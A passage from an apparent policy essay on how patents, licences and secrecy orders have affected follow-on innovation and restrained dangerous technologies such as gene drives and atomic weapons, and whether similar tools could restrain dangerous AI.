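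Given the margins of error, the average increase could be anywhere from about 2% to 120%, and the 520% could be as low as about 50%. Patents that reach an appeal are also unusually valuable, and their owners have fought hard over them, so cancelling an ordinary patent would probably do less. The study also doesn't show that abolishing patents would help, since firms would then have less reason to invest in research and would favour inventions that are easy to keep secret.

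### Bell's free licences

In 1956 the US government settled an antitrust suit against the Bell System, the telephone monopoly whose laboratories later patented the convolutional network. The settlement made Bell license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners.

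Follow-on innovation rose by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies, according to the 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues. The increase was lasting but occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated that market, so a free licence was of little use to equipment makers that had nobody to sell to. The study covers only one company and one order, which also kept Bell out of most other industries, so newcomers there gained both free licences and an assurance that Bell would not compete with them.

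### Letting inventors read patents sooner

A patent combines a right to exclude with a duty to disclose, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a change in later research. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) studies a case where only access to the documents changed. Between 1975 and 1997 the US patent office expanded a network of patent libraries. These were the only places outside the office's headquarters where the public could consult patents, according to the three economists' summary for the Cato Institute. A new library let local inventors read patents without changing anyone's right to enforce them.

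Furman and colleagues found in a 2018 working paper that after a patent library opened, local patenting rose by 8% to 20% compared with similar regions. Inventors drew more on ideas from far away, and more new businesses and jobs appeared nearby. The increase in patenting was largest in fields where patents are more informative, and it ended once the internet arrived. Some of the extra patents may reflect better filing rather than more inventing, since a library also helps people write applications, but the new businesses suggest that this was not the whole effect.

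A change in the US rule on publishing patent applications provides a larger test. Before late 2000, the patent office kept applications confidential until it granted them. Since then it has published most of them after 18 months, as European offices already did. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared US patents with European patents on the same inventions. The change did not affect the European patents, so if citations rose only for the US ones, the cause was probably the change and not the quality of the inventions.

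The rule brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half, and US patents then received more citations, sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, apparently because firms learned of rivals' work in time to avoid repeating it. Related but more distant patents overlapped more, which suggests that inventors were also borrowing ideas from further away. The firms most exposed to slow patent grants, which had the most to gain from early publication, increased their research spending. Hegde and colleagues estimate the increase at 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay.

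More follow-on work doesn't necessarily mean more breakthroughs. Boot and Vladimirov (2025) studied the same rule and found that the share of "nondisruptive" patents, which extend earlier work without displacing it, rose substantially, according to the summary in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). Earlier publication may have encouraged firms to make small improvements to inventions they could now read about. Some firms may also have chosen not to patent their boldest inventions, which a study of patents would not detect.

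A firm that publishes its research can benefit when others build on it. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) found that when follow-on public research on a company's paper doubled, the chance that the company's authors published again rose from 50% to about 59%, and the chance that they later obtained a patent rose from about 30% to 37%. The study covers corporate science in general, so the size of the benefit in AI is unknown.

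### Why exclusion slowed some follow-on work and not the rest

Sampat and Williams attribute the difference between the effects of Celera's contracts and gene patents to researchers' access. Scientists had to accept Celera's terms before using its data, and one told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her graduate students. Anyone could download the sequence of a patented gene from a public database. In a survey they cite, only about 5% of academic laboratory scientists said they regularly checked whether their research materials were patented. Genetically engineered mice fit the same pattern. DuPont restricted their use through licences, and when the restrictions ended, citations to papers on those mice rose by 20% to 40%.

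But access cannot explain the court study's results, because the text of every cancelled patent was already public. Enforcement probably explains more of the difference, since every patent in that study had been the subject of a lawsuit, while owners of gene patents very rarely went to court. Gene patents may also have been too narrow to stop much research, or researchers may have ignored them. Sampat and Williams could not tell these explanations apart, because licences are almost always confidential.

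When a patent owner does enforce its rights, the effect depends on whether the two sides can agree on a licence. Galasso and Schankerman use a model to show how a deal can fail even when both sides would gain. In their example, two small firms could each develop an improvement to a patented method for $6 million. The improvement is worth either $10 million or $7 million. The small firms know which, but the patent owner thinks the two are equally likely and can make only one offer, to one of the firms. That firm would accept a fee of $1 million in either case, but a fee of $4 million only if the improvement is worth $10 million. The owner asks for $4 million because it expects to make $2 million on average that way. Half the time, the firm refuses and nobody develops the improvement.

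Without the patent, neither firm needs permission, but each risks duplicating the other's work. If both invest, each has an even chance of winning a market that is too small to cover two sets of costs. In the model, at least one of them goes ahead 72% of the time, so the patent reduces follow-on work. The patent instead increases follow-on work if the owner thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the improvement is worth $10 million. The owner then asks for $1 million, and the improvement always goes ahead, compared with 58% of the time without the patent.

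Small firms are in the worst position to make a deal because they have few patents to trade, and for complex products they may need licences from several owners. Williams describes another obstacle in Celera's case, where a firm that asked for a licence had to reveal its product idea to a company that could develop the idea itself.

Earlier disclosure avoids these problems because reading a document requires no deal. An inventor who learns of a rival's patent can build on it, work around it or drop a duplicate project. It is therefore unsurprising that disclosure sped up follow-on work even though exclusion sometimes slowed it in the same patent system. None of these studies measures the net effect of patents, which would also have to include inventions that nobody would have made or disclosed without them.

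### How closely AI resembles these cases

| Condition that mattered elsewhere | Is it true of AI? |
|---|---|
| Products combine many patented parts | Yes. One chatbot may use patented methods for attention, batching and computer use |
| Many different firms own the patents | Unclear |
| Large owners face small followers | Yes for start-ups, but not between the leading labs |
| Owners enforce their patents | Seldom so far |
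| Outsiders can obtain the material | Only where the developer publishes papers or weights |
| Inventors learn mainly from patents | No. Papers usually appear much sooner |

*AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) used a language model trained on patent texts to identify AI patents. It found that a few large private firms dominate ownership in the United States, while in China universities and state-owned companies also hold many of the patents. Concentrated ownership should make blocking less likely, since a newcomer has fewer owners to deal with. Worldwide, though, ownership looks scattered, since even Samsung's AI applications in 2025 were few compared with the number of AI patents granted that year.

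The same study found that Chinese AI inventors rely heavily on US technology and that less knowledge flows the other way. Chinese inventors have evidently been able to learn from US patents, but the study did not test whether patents blocked anyone. Cao and Cai (2026), also listed in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, found that AI patents became less disruptive over the two decades to 2020 in almost every branch of the field. That trend could have many causes besides patents.

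AI's core patents currently look more like gene patents than like the ones in the court study. The methods are public and widely used, and the owners rarely sue, so these patents have probably had little effect on follow-on work. That could change if a large owner such as Google began to demand licences. Start-ups would probably suffer most, because the leading labs have patents of their own to trade. The court study is less useful for judging the suits that patent owners without products have begun to bring against AI firms. Only 12 of its cases involved a known patent troll, since such owners usually settle long before an appeal.

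Secrecy at the leading labs is closer to Celera's contracts, but stricter. Celera let anyone see its data, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither their training methods nor the weights of their main models. The loss of 20% to 30% on Celera's genes gives reason to expect that withholding research material slows outsiders, but the percentage can't be applied to AI, because a rival lab can find another way to train a model and nobody could invent a different human genome. Celera's advantage also ended on a date that everyone knew in advance.

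The findings on disclosure are a better guide to the direction of its effect in AI than to the size. Patent libraries helped when inventors had no other way to read patents, and their effect vanished once patents were online. An AI researcher who can read a paper the day it appears gains little from a patent application published 18 months after filing. Publishing applications early matters more when a firm patents a method without writing a paper about it.

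## Have patents been used to hold back dangerous technology before?

Celera's contracts slowed useful research on human genes, so an owner might also use exclusive rights to slow dangerous research on purpose. A few patent owners have tried this, mostly in biotechnology. Governments have gone further and kept weapons-related inventions secret by controlling the patents on them.

### How a gene drive spreads

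An animal with one copy of a gene normally passes it to half its offspring. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that nearly all the offspring inherit. Biologists can build one with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool in which a guide molecule directs an enzyme, usually Cas9, to cut DNA at a chosen place. They insert the genes for the guide and the enzyme into a chromosome at the place the guide matches. When the altered animal mates with a wild one, the offspring inherits one chromosome with the drive and one without. Cas9 cuts the chromosome without the drive, and the cell repairs the cut using the other chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across. The offspring can then pass the drive to all its young, where the process repeats. A drive can spread this way even if it mildly harms the animals that carry it, as the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues explained in 2014 in *Concerning RNA-guided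 gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*.

Suppose biologists release enough mosquitoes with the drive on both chromosomes to make up 1% of a population, copying never fails, and the drive does no harm. An ordinary gene would stay at about 1%. With a drive, a mosquito passes on a drive-free chromosome only if it inherited two of them, so the drive-free share of chromosomes starts at 99% and is squared each generation. By the eighth generation 72% of chromosomes carry the drive, and by the tenth more than 99% do. A real drive would spread more slowly, because copying sometimes fails and some animals develop resistance.

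Biologists hope to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes and invasive rats. But a few escaped animals could change a wild species in several countries, and the change would be hard to reverse.

### Esvelt's plan

Esvelt worked out the CRISPR gene drive mostly on paper, and Harvard University first filed for a patent on it on 8 January 2014. Within months, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier of the University of California, San Diego, independently had the same idea. They used it to turn fruit flies yellow, and about 97% of the second generation were yellow, according to EpiGenie's *Cas9 the Ultimate Gene Driving Machine*. They kept the flies behind several layers of tubes, boxes and locked doors, but George Church, a Harvard geneticist, called publishing the work "a step too far". MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016) described the safety controls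 as less than perfect. Esvelt imagined yellow flies spreading across the country and the public losing its trust in scientists.

In October 2016 he announced a plan to prevent such risks. He would use patents to make university scientists disclose gene drive experiments before starting them and follow safety procedures that he and other researchers had agreed on in 2015. Scientists who refused would have to work on something else or face enforcement. He compared the plan to copyleft, in which programmers use their copyright to keep later versions of their code open. He hoped to use the basic CRISPR patents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as well as the Harvard application, and was talking to the universities' lawyers about it.

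Jacob Sherkow, a law professor then at New York Law School, told MIT Technology Review that a patent owner can impose such conditions on licensees but might have to sue people to make them take a licence. Patent owners could sue American universities but traditionally left basic researchers alone. Esvelt said he wanted to test the law.

### Why the plan changed little

Harvard's patent came too late to affect the early experiments. The European Patent Office granted the European patent on 25 December 2019 (*RNA-guided gene drives*, 2019), and the US patent followed on 7 January 2020. Harvard had only a pending application when Esvelt announced his plan, and patent offices first published that application in July 2015, after Gantz and Bier had made their yellow flies.

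The basic CRISPR patents were a better prospect in 2016, since some were already in force and covered editing in animal cells. The Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre that manages CRISPR patents for itself, Harvard and MIT, gives academics free use of them. Its policy, set out in *Licensing gene editing systems*, doesn't require universities and other non-profits to have a written licence for research. Broad would have had to change that policy to attach Esvelt's conditions, and it has not done so.

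Harvard would also have found it harder to sue the California laboratory than one at a private university, because the University of California is a state institution. In *Florida Prepaid v. College Savings Bank* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that patent owners generally cannot sue a state for damages without its consent. Harvard could at most have asked a court to order the university's staff to stop.

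Esvelt also needed to know about an experiment before he could threaten anyone over it. By the time a university laboratory publishes its results, it has already taken the risk that he wanted to discuss in advance. A believable threat might still have persuaded some laboratories to disclose earlier. Esvelt said most scientists would accept openness if everyone else did, because they keep quiet mainly for fear that a rival will publish first. But a patent could not guarantee this, since it applies only in the countries that granted it.

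Which countries a patent covers matters more for gene drives than for most inventions, because a drive released in a country where Harvard has no patent could spread into countries where it does. The European Patent Office's record for Harvard's patents lists grants or applications in the United States, Europe, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Singapore and South Africa. South Africa is the only African country on the list, although Africa has most of the world's malaria deaths and is where biologists are most likely to want to release a mosquito drive.

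The US patent is narrower than the idea behind it. *RNA-guided gene drives* (2020) describes drives that use many kinds of DNA-binding protein, but all its claims require Cas9. The first claim covers only fungi, plants, insects and non-human mammals, so it leaves out a simple drive in a fish. It also requires the drive to carry its own Cas9, which appears to leave out a safer design that Church's group tested in yeast. In that design, the researchers supplied Cas9 separately so that the drive could not spread by itself. This gap suits Esvelt's purpose, because it gives researchers a reason to prefer the safer design.

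Harvard does not appear to have sued anyone over the patent or to have issued a licence on Esvelt's disclosure terms. Gene drive researchers did change their practice, but mostly for reasons other than the patent. Gantz, Bier and Church were among the scientists who joined Esvelt in recommending laboratory precautions in 2015, more than four years before the patent existed. Esvelt also set an example. He published his designs for mice that resist Lyme disease before doing any laboratory work, and he held public meetings on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, where he hoped to test the mice.

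By 2018 Esvelt was putting more emphasis on keeping companies out. That November he argued in *Gene drive should be a nonprofit technology* that only non-profits should develop gene drives for the foreseeable future, and acknowledged that this would not help his own patent revenue. His 2020 *Briefing on Gene Drive Technology* told the European Parliament that intellectual property could keep gene drives non-profit. It also called for a registry in which researchers would share proposals before experiments and need a local community's sponsorship to proceed, so patents had evidently not given him the disclosure he wanted in 2016.

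Patents are better suited to excluding companies than to supervising universities, because a company has to sell its product openly and its investors would worry about a lawsuit. But Esvelt doesn't own the gene drive patent, and Harvard could license it to a company. ETC Group, a campaign organisation critical of new biotechnology, pointed out that the application listed more than 50 weeds and almost 200 herbicides, according to the campaign site GMWatch. ETC Group saw this as a business case for licensing the patent to agrochemical companies and objected to any private body having that power. Several claims in the US patent do cover drives that make weeds or pests vulnerable to a chemical, though those claims also let the patent's owner refuse permission for that use.

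### The Broad Institute's licences

In September 2016, a month before Esvelt announced his plan, the Broad Institute licensed its CRISPR patents to the seed and pesticide company Monsanto on condition that Monsanto did not use them for gene drives. A licence that forbids named uses of a technology is a use-restricted licence, which biotechnology lawyers call an ethical licence.

| Licensee | Year | Forbidden uses |
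|---|---|---|
| Editas Medicine | 2014 | Modifying human germ cells or embryos; modifying animal cells to make organs for transplant |
| Monsanto | 2016 | Gene drives; sterile seeds; most changes to tobacco |
| DuPont Pioneer and firms licensed jointly with it | 2017 | Gene drives; sterile seeds; tobacco products for human use |

Issi Rozen, then Broad's chief business officer, wrote in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* that Broad imposed the bans because gene drives could disrupt ecosystems, sterile seeds would force farmers to buy new seed each year, and smoking is extremely harmful. The bans are narrow enough that companies may still edit naturally sterile plants and use tobacco plants for basic research or to manufacture medicines. Rozen said that US regulators already oversaw many of these issues but that Broad wanted explicit restrictions as well.

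It is hard to tell whether the bans stopped anything. No company had sold sterile seeds in the three decades since they were first proposed, and a United Nations body had recommended a moratorium in 2000. The gene drive ban is more likely to have mattered. Monsanto sold the weedkiller glyphosate, to which many weeds had become resistant, and a gene drive that made those weeds vulnerable again would have helped its business. ETC Group said that Monsanto was watching gene drives closely, but there is no public evidence that it planned to make one.

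In Rozen's account, Broad's licence forbids Monsanto to use CRISPR to make seeds sterile, but Monsanto could still sell fertile seeds under a contract that forbids farmers to replant them. Commentators have sometimes overstated this restriction. Sherkow (2017), for example, wrote in *Patent Protection for CRISPR* that the licence essentially requires Monsanto to let farmers save and resow seed.

The Broad Institute's *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* still lists gene drives, sterile seeds and increased tobacco consumption among the uses its agricultural licences do not permit. It also excludes human germline editing, which makes changes that a person's descendants would inherit. Broad says it has granted more than 200 non-exclusive gene-editing licences since 2014, so many companies have been willing to accept its terms.

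These licences don't bind the universities where scientists have done most gene drive research. Gantz and Bier needed no contract with Monsanto or Broad to make their flies, and an academic laboratory today can use Broad's patents for research without signing anything. The Broad licences may keep companies from commercialising gene drives, but they don't reduce the risk of the laboratory accident that worried Esvelt.

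### The debate over use-restricted licences

*The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte, Sherkow and colleagues, 2017) makes the case for the Broad approach. It argues that a licence can restrain a technology while legislators are still deciding what to do. Only the patent owner has to agree to the restriction, whereas a law or professional standard needs many people's consent. The owner often developed the technology and may be the first to see how others could misuse it. Courts can enforce a licence, unlike most professional guidelines, and the two sides can fit its terms to a particular business. Guerrini and colleagues regard licences as a complement to public regulation and urge owners to publish their restrictions, as Broad did.

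Their argument works best when an owner has little to lose. Licensees usually expect a discount for accepting restrictions, so the owner earns less by imposing them. Broad is a non-profit research institute with a public mission, and McMahon (2020), in *Biotechnology, health and patents as private governance tools*, doubts that commercial patent owners would often impose such restrictions. A company might also choose restrictions that hurt its competitors and describe them as ethical.

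Courts also do not enforce a licence on their own initiative. The patent owner has to discover the breach, pay for a lawsuit and accept losing a customer, and usually nobody else can sue in its place. If Broad stopped caring about gene drives, the public could do little to hold Monsanto to the contract.

A second patent owner can weaken or strengthen the first owner's restrictions. A company that can choose between two owners' methods will tend to pick the one with fewer conditions, but if it needs both methods, either owner can forbid a use. The Broad Institute and the University of California hold rival CRISPR patents, and Broad's 2025 account of their dispute, *For journalists*, says that a company might need licences from both. In agriculture, Broad largely solved this problem by partnering with DuPont Pioneer, which controlled rights under the California patents. Broad's *Removing a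 major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* explains that the two offer joint licences that keep Broad's bans.

Broad's control also depends on its patents surviving. In May 2025 the Federal Circuit told the patent office's board to reconsider whether the California group was first to invent CRISPR editing in animal and plant cells. Even if Broad wins, its earliest patents should expire in 2033. Guerrini and colleagues see expiry as an advantage, because a temporary patent gives governments time to write rules without letting a private owner set them forever. That is reasonable if governments use the time. Gene drives will still be able to spread after the patents expire, and by then they will probably be easier to make.

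The objection about accountability would remain even if patents lasted forever and owners enforced them well. McMahon argues that patent owners decide, with little outside supervision, how others may use an invention. European law lets patent offices refuse a patent on moral grounds, but they apply that test before granting the patent, not when the owner later decides whom to license. Governments can order an owner to grant licences but rarely do. McMahon would prefer decisions about ethical restrictions to be part of a wider system of regulation.

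In *The Regulatory Role of Patents in Innovative Health Research*, Nicol and Nielsen see a possible benefit in using licences to set the same rule in every country where the owner has a patent, even if those countries' governments cannot agree on one. But they are uneasy about letting patent owners decide what is ethical on subjects where governments would normally seek public agreement first.

Patent owners' restrictions on research can divide scientists. The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which owns patents on human embryonic stem cells, limited the use of the cells with non-human embryos while Congress was threatening to restrict federal funding. Sherkow reports that some scientists saw the limits as an attempt to impose religious views on secular research. An owner that forbids work it considers dangerous can also block research that many scientists consider valuable.

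A determined patent owner can stop other people from using a technology. Myriad Genetics held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which mutations raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It sent warning letters to other American laboratories that tested for these mutations, and nine of them stopped. This left Myriad as the only commercial provider, so patients who doubted its results could not get a second opinion elsewhere. McMahon reports that Myriad charged about $2,200 for a test. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody could patent isolated genes, competitors began offering tests for $995.

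McMahon uses Myriad to show the harm an unsupervised patent owner can do, but the case also shows what successful restraint would require. Myriad had a reason to find and pursue infringers because it was protecting its own revenue. The laboratories offered their tests openly and had lawful businesses to protect. Someone making a gene drive in secret would be much harder to find and might not care about a lawsuit. The case is good evidence that patents can deter visible, law-abiding competitors, but it doesn't show that they would deter a secretive or reckless user.

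### Szilard's secret patent and the atomic bomb

Governments can enforce secrecy with criminal law, but one of the earliest attempts to hide a dangerous invention through the patent system came from an inventor, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 while living in London. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike more atoms, and the process would multiply until it released an enormous amount of energy. He applied for a British patent in June 1934, although he did not yet know which element would sustain the reaction.

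Szilard recognised that the idea could lead to a bomb and did not want the patent to become public. British law allowed an inventor to assign a patent to a military department, which could keep it secret. The War Office saw no need for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936. Britain did not publish it until 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

The Admiralty kept Szilard's patent secret, but other physicists also arrived at the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann obtained the results that led physicists to recognise nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Early in 1939 Szilard urged colleagues to withhold research showing that fission released extra neutrons. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, published its measurements that spring, and then applied for its own patents. Physicists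 who had never read Szilard's patent could now see that a chain reaction might be possible. The patent's secrecy may have delayed some work between 1936 and 1939, but until fission was discovered nobody knew how to carry out the idea.

During the Second World War the US government acquired rights to inventions from the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the atomic bomb, and secretly filed patent applications on many of them. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Patenting the Bomb* (2008), describes this as an attempt to secure a government monopoly over nuclear technology. The patents could prevent an American company from claiming the methods and demanding payment, but a foreign government would not have obeyed them.

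Congress replaced this arrangement with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act abolished patents on inventions useful only for making nuclear fuel or atomic weapons and required the government to compensate owners whose patents it revoked. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to patent methods for producing nuclear power but kept the ban on patents for inventions useful only in atomic weapons.

The 1954 Act allows patents on inventions with both peaceful and military uses, but such a patent gives its owner no rights over the invention's use in an atomic weapon. If an engineer patents a valve that works equally well in a power station and a bomb, she can sue a power company that copies it but cannot use the patent to stop a weapons maker. The law therefore prevents patent owners from restricting atomic weapons the way Broad restricted gene drives. Congress wanted the government to make decisions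 about the bomb, and it relied on secrecy laws and control of nuclear material to restrain everyone else.

### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the US government a more general power. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The office can renew the order every year for as long as the agency considers it necessary. An inventor who deliberately breaks the order can go to prison for up to two years and may lose the right to a patent. The government may owe inventors compensation for damage caused by the secrecy. For six months after filing in the United States, inventors also need permission to apply for a patent abroad.

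About 6,000 secrecy orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to figures that the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, obtained from the patent office. The office added only about a hundred new ones in a typical year of the 2010s, out of some 600,000 applications, so most of those in force are old ones that agencies have renewed. Outsiders cannot judge how many still protect something dangerous, because the inventions are secret.

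The Act applies to inventions in patent applications, so a firm that doesn't file one never receives a secrecy order. Publishing before filing can also make an order pointless. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA encryption method publicly in 1977, some months before applying for a US patent, so a secrecy order on their application could not have hidden it. In 1978 the patent office issued an order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. He and the university protested, and the government withdrew the order within two months.

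The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), by the economist Daniel Gross, studies about 11,000 US patent applications that the government ordered kept secret, many of them for radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could track the inventions afterwards and compare them with inventions that had not been under an order.

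He found that secrecy kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also made the inventions harder to commercialise and reduced the later work that built on them. The reduction in later work fits the finding that earlier publication of US patent applications led to more follow-on work. Firms that received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960.

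The government chose which inventions to keep secret for their military value, which complicates Gross's comparison because demand for some of them may have fallen after 1945 for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Conditions were also unusually favourable to the government, because it was the main customer for many of these inventions and most inventors wanted to help win the war. Secrecy did not necessarily keep inventions from other countries. German engineers developed radar independently, and Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project.

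The secrecy orders also held back harmless work. Engineers could not read about a new radar component that they might have used in civilian equipment. The main advantage of a use-restricted licence is that it can forbid dangerous uses while allowing others. Monsanto's licence, for example, forbade gene drives but let the company use CRISPR for drought-resistant crops. A secrecy order is better at denying information to people who would ignore a licence, but only until they discover the invention themselves.

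## Could patents hold back dangerous AI?

Esvelt's plan for gene drives relied on Harvard's patent application. Nobody seems to have tried to use a patent to restrain a dangerous AI capability, but four proposals would restrain AI through intellectual property. An activist could patent a technique and refuse to license it. Developers could share their models on ethical terms enforced by an independent body. Companies could pool their patents and license them only to firms that follow agreed rules. A developer could release a model under a licence that forbids harmful uses. The activist's plan depends on patents alone, while the other three can also use copyright and contract law.

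### An activist who refuses every licence

People who worry about advanced AI have debated on online forums a plan in which an activist group invents or predicts a technique that AI labs will need, patents it, and sues any lab that uses it. A patent troll sues to collect a fee, but the activist group would turn down any fee because it wants the lab to stop.

US law does not require patent owners to use their inventions. In *Continental Paper Bag v. Eastern Paper Bag* (1908), the Supreme Court let a company enforce a patent on a bag-making machine that it had chosen not to use. Congress later wrote into the patent statute that owners do not lose their remedies by refusing to use or license an invention.

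Patent applicants don't need a working version of their invention. Some supporters therefore suggest that activists file on many ideas that might matter, without doing the research that would advance them. If a lab later makes one of the ideas work, the activist can sue. Sceptics reply that large software companies have put up with patent trolls for decades without abandoning any important technology. One participant in the debate thought an activist would need hundreds of millions of dollars before the labs took the threat seriously.

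### Shared models with a common enforcer

Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner, who study law and ethics, proposed a scheme called Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE) in the journal *Science*. Schmit and Wagner explain it in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023). A developer would release a model or dataset for free, on condition that users follow ethical rules and apply the same terms to anything they build from it. The rules might require users to assess and disclose risks, label deepfakes or report bias.

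Each developer would also give the same quasi-governmental body the power to enforce its licence. Suppose a firm builds hiring software on a CAITE model, finds that it rejects older applicants unfairly, and tells nobody. If an employee reported this, the body could act on behalf of the original developer, which might never have sued. The body could also issue warnings, recall models and revise the rules as the technology changed. Schmit and Wagner call it a "troll for good". This arrangement would remove one weakness of the Broad Institute's CRISPR licences, which is that only the Broad Institute is likely to enforce them.

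Schmit and Wagner leave open who would run the body and who would write its rules. They expect firms that stay outside to struggle as the stock of shared models and data grows. This is plausible for a start-up that builds on other people's models, but much less so for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which train their own main models and don't share them. A start-up can also avoid the terms by choosing a model that Alibaba or DeepSeek has already released under the Apache or MIT licence.

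A private body cannot fine anyone on its own authority, so the fine would have to be a term of the licence. US courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that punish a breach instead of compensating for it. The scheme would therefore work much better with a statute behind it, but its main attraction was that it did not have to wait for legislators.

It is also unclear how far copyleft terms on a dataset extend to models trained on it. *The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licence that extends the duties attached to open-source code to AI models trained on that code. Such a licence binds only developers who need permission to train on the code. If a court regards the training as fair use, which needs no permission, the developer can ignore the terms.

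### Patent pools with rules of conduct

A patent pool is an agreement among several owners to license their patents to each other, and often to outsiders, as a package. Calvin and Leung give the example of the DVD6C Licensing Group, in which Samsung, Toshiba and six other companies pooled their patents on DVDs. A manufacturer could get one licence from the group instead of negotiating with each owner.

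Calvin and Leung suggest that AI developers could pool their patents and agree on how others may use them. One company can already refuse to license its patents to makers of autonomous weapons, and a pool would extend the refusal to every member's patents. The pool could also expel members that broke its rules.

The pool wouldn't need to sue its own members, because they would have agreed to its rules. But an outsider has little reason to accept the rules unless it fears being sued for using the patents without a licence. The large AI companies have hardly ever sued over their patents, so most developers already use the patented techniques freely. To get outsiders to follow its rules, the pool would have to threaten the kind of lawsuits its members have so far avoided.

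The members' most valuable methods are also mostly secret, so a patent pool would not cover those methods. Calvin and Leung mention that members could share trade secrets and research as well. That would make membership more attractive, but it would also help weaker members catch up. A pool designed to restrain dangerous uses could then speed up development of the underlying models.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

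Use-restricted licences are the only one of the four proposals that many AI developers have adopted. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed that developers who share code and models attach legally enforceable limits on what people do with them. Such licences are often called Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), developers have released the image generator Stable Diffusion, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and many of DeepSeek's models under licences that forbid uses such as generating harmful content.

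The OpenRAIL family of licences restricts how a model may be used but otherwise lets people use, change and redistribute it freely, provided they pass the restrictions on. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) explains that OpenRAIL's supporters want models to circulate much as open-source code does. Other licences are stricter, and one, AI Pubs RAIL, allows only research.

A developer probably has grounds to sue someone who breaks such a licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can be copyright infringement. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. The developer also can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded, and someone using it to write malware is unlikely to obey the licence. Anyone can avoid the terms by training their own model or choosing one without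 restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* concludes that the effectiveness of these licences still needs research, so the number of models that carry them is not evidence that they prevent harm.

Dennis Crouch (2024), a patent law professor, doubts that any of these rights should be a primary tool for regulating AI. He argues in the *Missouri Law Review* that intellectual property guides how firms innovate but doesn't provide the right tools for dealing with biased algorithms, privacy breaches or concentrated power. Trade secrecy can make regulation harder by hiding information that regulators need.

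### Eight steps to stopping a laboratory

The activist's plan is the hardest test of whether patents could restrain a capability, because it doesn't need the labs' cooperation. The plan works only if all eight of its steps succeed.

The activist must describe the technique before any lab publishes it or applies for a patent. The labs have more researchers and far more computing power, so the activist would have to guess which ideas will matter. Filing patent applications on 200 guesses at about $50,000 each would cost about $10 million, and most would probably be worthless.

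The patent must then cover what the labs do. An activist cannot claim a capability, such as finding security flaws in software. In 1854 the Supreme Court rejected Samuel Morse's claim to every use of electromagnetism for printing characters at a distance, though he kept narrower claims to his telegraph. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), it held that an owner who claims a whole class of things must enable skilled readers to make and use all of it. The activist would have to claim one particular method, and the labs could look for another.

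This rule makes it harder to patent guesses. A patent is invalid if it describes an idea too vaguely for a skilled reader to carry out, so an activist who gets a valid patent has to give every lab a working method. Critics of the plan have compared it to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

The activist also has to discover that a lab is using the method, which is rarely possible for training methods. If the activist finds out, the lab will ask a court or the patent office to cancel the patent, arguing that it covers an abstract idea or that earlier publications make it invalid. A broad claim is more likely to cover what the lab does but is also easier to cancel.

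#### Winning an order to stop

A win in court usually brings money, and an injunction, an order to stop using the invention, is harder to get. Until 2006 US courts almost always granted one after finding infringement. That year the Supreme Court decided a case between eBay and MercExchange, a company that owned patents on online marketplaces. It rejected the general rule and, as Fed Circuit Blog's *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.* explains, required patent owners to show four things:

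- They have suffered an injury that cannot be repaired.
- Money would not be an adequate remedy.
- The balance of hardships between the two sides favours an injunction.
- An injunction would not harm the public interest.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by three other justices, added that some firms use patents "primarily for obtaining licensing fees" and could demand exorbitant fees by threatening an injunction. According to Patent Court, a reference site on US patent litigation, lawyers often cite this opinion to argue that courts should be less willing to grant injunctions to non-practising entities.

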